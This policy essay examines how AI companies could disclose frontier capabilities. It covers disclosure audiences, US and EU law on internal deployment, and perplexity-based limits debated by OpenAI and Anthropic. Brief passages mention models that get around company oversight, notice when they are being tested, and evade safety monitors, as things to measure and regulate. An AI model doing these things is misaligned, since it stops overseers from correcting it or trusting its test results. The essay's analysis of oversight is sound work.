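Rumours usually give AI companies some knowledge of what their rivals are developing. Buck's account of gossip suggests that leading companies know a good deal about one another's work, and newspapers reported on Q*, the project behind o1, long before its launch. Keeping quiet about a capability may therefore hide it better from the public than from the rivals it was meant to mislead. Still, rumours help rivals less than demonstrations do, since the reports about Q* don't seem to have helped any competitor match it before OpenAI showed that it worked.

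If a company's lead is smaller than its rivals fear, it could calm them by saying so, but only if they believed it. The Americans armed faster in response to Khrushchev's boasts because they had no reliable way to check them. AI companies also have reasons to exaggerate their leads, since a large lead attracts investors and staff. A company that claims to be only slightly ahead, on the other hand, might be trying to make its rivals relax.

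## Disclosing capabilities without disclosing methods

A company that wants people to believe its account of its progress has to let somebody check that account, but it can do this without publishing how its systems work. To anticipate a jump, outsiders need to know how capable the best unreleased systems are and how fast they are improving, but they don't need to know how those systems are trained.

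### Bostrom's kinds of openness

Bostrom argued that AI developers can be more or less open about their source code, scientific results, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He thought sharing safety techniques and goals was plausibly good for people alive today and for future generations. He worried that sharing code, scientific results and "possibly capability" would tighten the race to develop AI, though he also thought that openness about capabilities would help societies prepare.

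Bostrom worried about sharing code and science mainly because shared algorithms bring developers closer together. That reason doesn't apply to disclosing capabilities, because a rival who reads a test score gets no algorithm. A score could still tighten the race by changing how much rivals spend and how many risks they take, as in the race model where publishing close scores makes both teams less careful. Bostrom favoured a partial openness in which outsiders help with an AI project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals.

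He also gave a reason to doubt that publishing methods would prevent jumps. If development is completely closed, each developer has to make every discovery itself, which favours large organisations. If everyone shares the same ideas, a small group might add the last one needed for a jump. So where plenty of chips are already available to run a better algorithm, he thought openness would make a small group more likely to gain control of the future.

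### What a score gives away

A test score alone reveals little about methods, because a higher score could come from more chips, better data or a new algorithm. Each additional figure a company discloses narrows the possibilities. If two companies' models score the same and one company discloses that it used an eighth of the computation, the other learns that an eightfold saving exists and is worth looking for.

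Anthropic released a figure of this kind on 4 December 2026, when its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that people tend to overestimate how much computation the company uses. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anyone who had assumed five times that amount had underestimated the efficiency of Anthropic's methods at least fivefold. McCandlish did not disclose the methods, but competitors now know that there are more efficiency gains to find than they thought.

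### Four audiences

A company can tell different people different things. The options below could be combined.

| Option | What it would reveal about a hidden jump | What it would leak | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public scores for the best internal model | The size of the gap, to everyone | That the capability exists, and roughly how far ahead the company is | Nobody outside until the model's release |
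| Confidential reports to governments | The size of the gap, to officials | Little, unless officials pass it on | Nobody, if officials get only a summary |
| Access for outside evaluators | The gap, its likely causes and any errors in the company's figures | Details of methods, to a few people sworn to secrecy | The evaluators |
| Early access for defenders | One dangerous ability, to people who can guard against it | Whatever the partners learn by using the model | The partners, in their own field |

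Public scores would have helped most in several of the cases above, such as AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. A company can still mislead people by publishing scores only when it likes them, so it matters that scores come out on a fixed schedule. Outsiders can check old scores once the company releases the model, which gives the company some reason to be honest, but they can't do this for a model that stays internal.

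Confidential reports give a government time to prepare without alerting rivals. But they don't help hospitals or software companies unless officials pass on a warning, and they leave the judgement to a small group, which Kokotajlo fears.

Outside evaluators can investigate the causes of a jump most deeply, but METR's experience at Anthropic shows that a company can still prevent them from telling anyone what they found. Some evaluators now work inside the companies for longer periods. Examples include METR's arrangement with Anthropic and a pilot of "embedded evaluations" at OpenAI, which Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, advertises on the page for its *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026).

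Giving defenders early access works when they have something to fix, such as a software flaw. It would do little about a jump in a model's ability to do AI research, because outside groups could not patch against it.

### What the law requires for internal models

Most duties in AI law begin when a company offers a model to others. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how American and European rules, as of January 2026, treat models that a company uses only internally.

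California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both enacted in late 2025, address internal use most directly, in nearly identical terms. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must review its assessments before it releases a model or uses one "extensively" inside the company. Every quarter, it must also send the state a confidential summary of its internal-use risk assessments. But it must publish a report on a particular model only when it makes that model available to others.

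Neither law defines "extensively". A model can move gradually from experiments into daily work without a clear moment of deployment, and the company decides which changes to a model are large enough to need new disclosures. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February. By March it could be considerably more capable, although no single change seemed worth reporting. Even if the quarterly summaries were perfect, time horizons would grow about 1.8-fold between summaries at the current pace.

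The two states differ in some details:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of large developers | None | Required, with renewal every two years |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | For staff who handle safety risks | None in the act |

Neither state receives the underlying test results or can verify the summaries. Even an accurate summary can be uninformative, as Anthropic's public risk report in August was.

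SB 53 also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If McCandlish's figures are right, most of this year's Claude models may fall outside that definition. This depends on whether the figures include later training, such as reinforcement learning, which the law counts. Under any law with such a threshold, the better a company's secret methods are, the more capable a model it can build without reaching it.

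The European Union's AI Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", which probably includes internal deployment. It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper don't think this exemption covers the use of AI to speed up commercial model development. The act's rules for general-purpose models apply when a company places a model on the market. The preamble treats a model as on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service. Under this reading, which is untested, the rules would cover most models that staff use for real work.

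The EU's code of practice requires the companies that sign it to assess risks throughout a model's life and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. But they only have to submit detailed reports, with test results and descriptions of capabilities, for models on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mostly see a general description of the company's procedures.

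A bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, which is far more than anyone needs to detect a hidden jump. Yet the bill's main penalty is a ban on release, which doesn't threaten a company that doesn't plan to release its model. Officials would also have to know which company to ask, and they would have no reason to ask about a model they don't know exists.

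Kwon and Casper contrast all this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies submit trial plans before the trial starts. None of the AI rules they examined requires a company to tell the public how capable its best internal model is.

### A limit based on perplexity

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build tools that could slow AI development if necessary (Fortune, 2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Any agreement to slow down would need a measure of progress that companies could share. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) proposed perplexity as such a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and published OpenAI's figures.

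A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Let *p* be the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The model's log-perplexity, also called its loss, is the average of −ln *p* over text it was not trained on. Perplexity is *e* raised to that average, and lower values of both are better. If a model always gave the correct token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity would be 0.69 and its perplexity 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

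Companies measure log-perplexity after pre-training and before post-training. Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge amount of text, and that the other methods mainly harness it. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he expects new "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects such models to be harder to audit and more likely to notice when someone is testing them.

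He therefore wants companies to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can monitor AI better. One possible milestone is a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. Eight days later, Altman and Brockman supported perplexity as a measure in their call for limits on superintelligence. Constantin reports that they described perplexity as OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ".

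OpenAI's figures revealed a speedup that outsiders had not been able to measure. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which means perplexity went from falling by about 2% a year to about 14%. The change began around February, and the public learned of it nine months later. Most of the models in the chart were already in use, so people learned more about where the progress was coming from than about what AI could do. But the chart also included an unreleased model from November.

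The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape came from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks Ord's explanation is possible but unlikely.

Comparing companies is harder than following one over time. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that −ln *p* adds up to 1,200 for each. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their log-perplexities are 0.92 and 0.71. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this problem. But the companies also use different test texts, and a common one would have to be one that none of them had trained on.

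The less accurate of two models can also have the better perplexity, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. Suppose two models each choose twice between two options. One gives the correct option a probability of 55% both times, so it is right both times and has a log-perplexity of 0.60. The other gives the correct option 95% and then 45%, so it is wrong once but has a better (lower) log-perplexity of 0.42.

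### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he also explained why he didn't think loss should be the basis for a limit. The last points on his charts are three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, on the company's index of capabilities. Insiders had told Axios about a gap like this ten days before Kaplan published a chart of it.

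Pachocki had acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would show competitors where the company stood. Within two weeks, a competitor published its own figures. This suggests that one company's disclosure can prompt a rival's, at least when both want an agreement. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who had no inside knowledge, suspected that METR's unredacted report on Anthropic already contained such figures. If so, Anthropic published figures in December that it had considered too sensitive a month before.

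Kaplan's main objection to a limit on loss is based partly on OpenAI's own models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures, with capability measured by Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch AI index:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

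The first three models had almost the same loss, and much of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

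He also thinks a limit could push companies to train smaller models and then rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that companies could use the wait to find better training methods. Those methods would then pile up unseen until someone raised the limit.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much a limit would slow progress. Among open reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as among the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. A limit would therefore at most halve the pace. If the same were true of time horizons, they would grow about 3.3-fold in a year instead of tenfold. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models, especially if their developers put all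 their effort into post-training.

Kaplan supports sharing loss figures but would base limits on three other measurements: a capability score taken after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would verify the figures for models that outsiders can't use. Amodei has separately proposed that after training a model that advances the frontier, companies wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. This would slow the feedback loop and give auditors time to examine the model before it helps build the next one.

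### Whether one number could expose hidden progress

The method behind OpenAI's reasoning models, the best-kept of its known secrets, is a good test of whether any single measure would reveal a secret advance. A public loss curve would have shown nothing unusual, since o1's loss was almost the same as GPT-4o's. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although capabilities improved enormously.

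In 2026, pre-training loss began to fall faster, but the broad capability indices showed no break in trend. Someone who watched only an index would have missed the acceleration.

Outsiders can verify training computation more easily than capabilities or methods, because chips are physical objects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes to limit the size of training runs and check compliance by tracking the chips. But algorithmic progress is by definition progress that doesn't come from more computation, and the proposal warns that advances in development methods could undermine the agreement.

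Scores on an ordinary benchmark eventually reach a ceiling. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, on which GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% two years later. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating. So even a secret model vastly better than GPT-4.1 could have beaten its score by only about three points.

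Combining measures would catch much more, but it would also reveal more about methods to competitors. If OpenAI had published both loss and capability scores for its internal models in early 2024, outsiders could have seen the reasoning breakthrough months before o1. Competitors could also have inferred from the unchanged loss that the gain came after pre-training, even if OpenAI had said nothing about reinforcement learning. Publishing only the capability scores would have warned the public while revealing less to rivals. Companies could report those scores promptly and either publish the loss figures later or show them only to auditors.

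Even a good index is hard for outsiders to check. According to *Epoch AI*, an online guide to that organisation's work, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public scores. Someone with access to the models and the tests has to confirm that a score means what the company says it does.

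Of Kaplan's three measurements, the estimate of how much AI speeds up research would give the earliest warning of a widening gap, since research accelerates before its results appear in finished models. It is also the hardest to publish with its evidence, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed.
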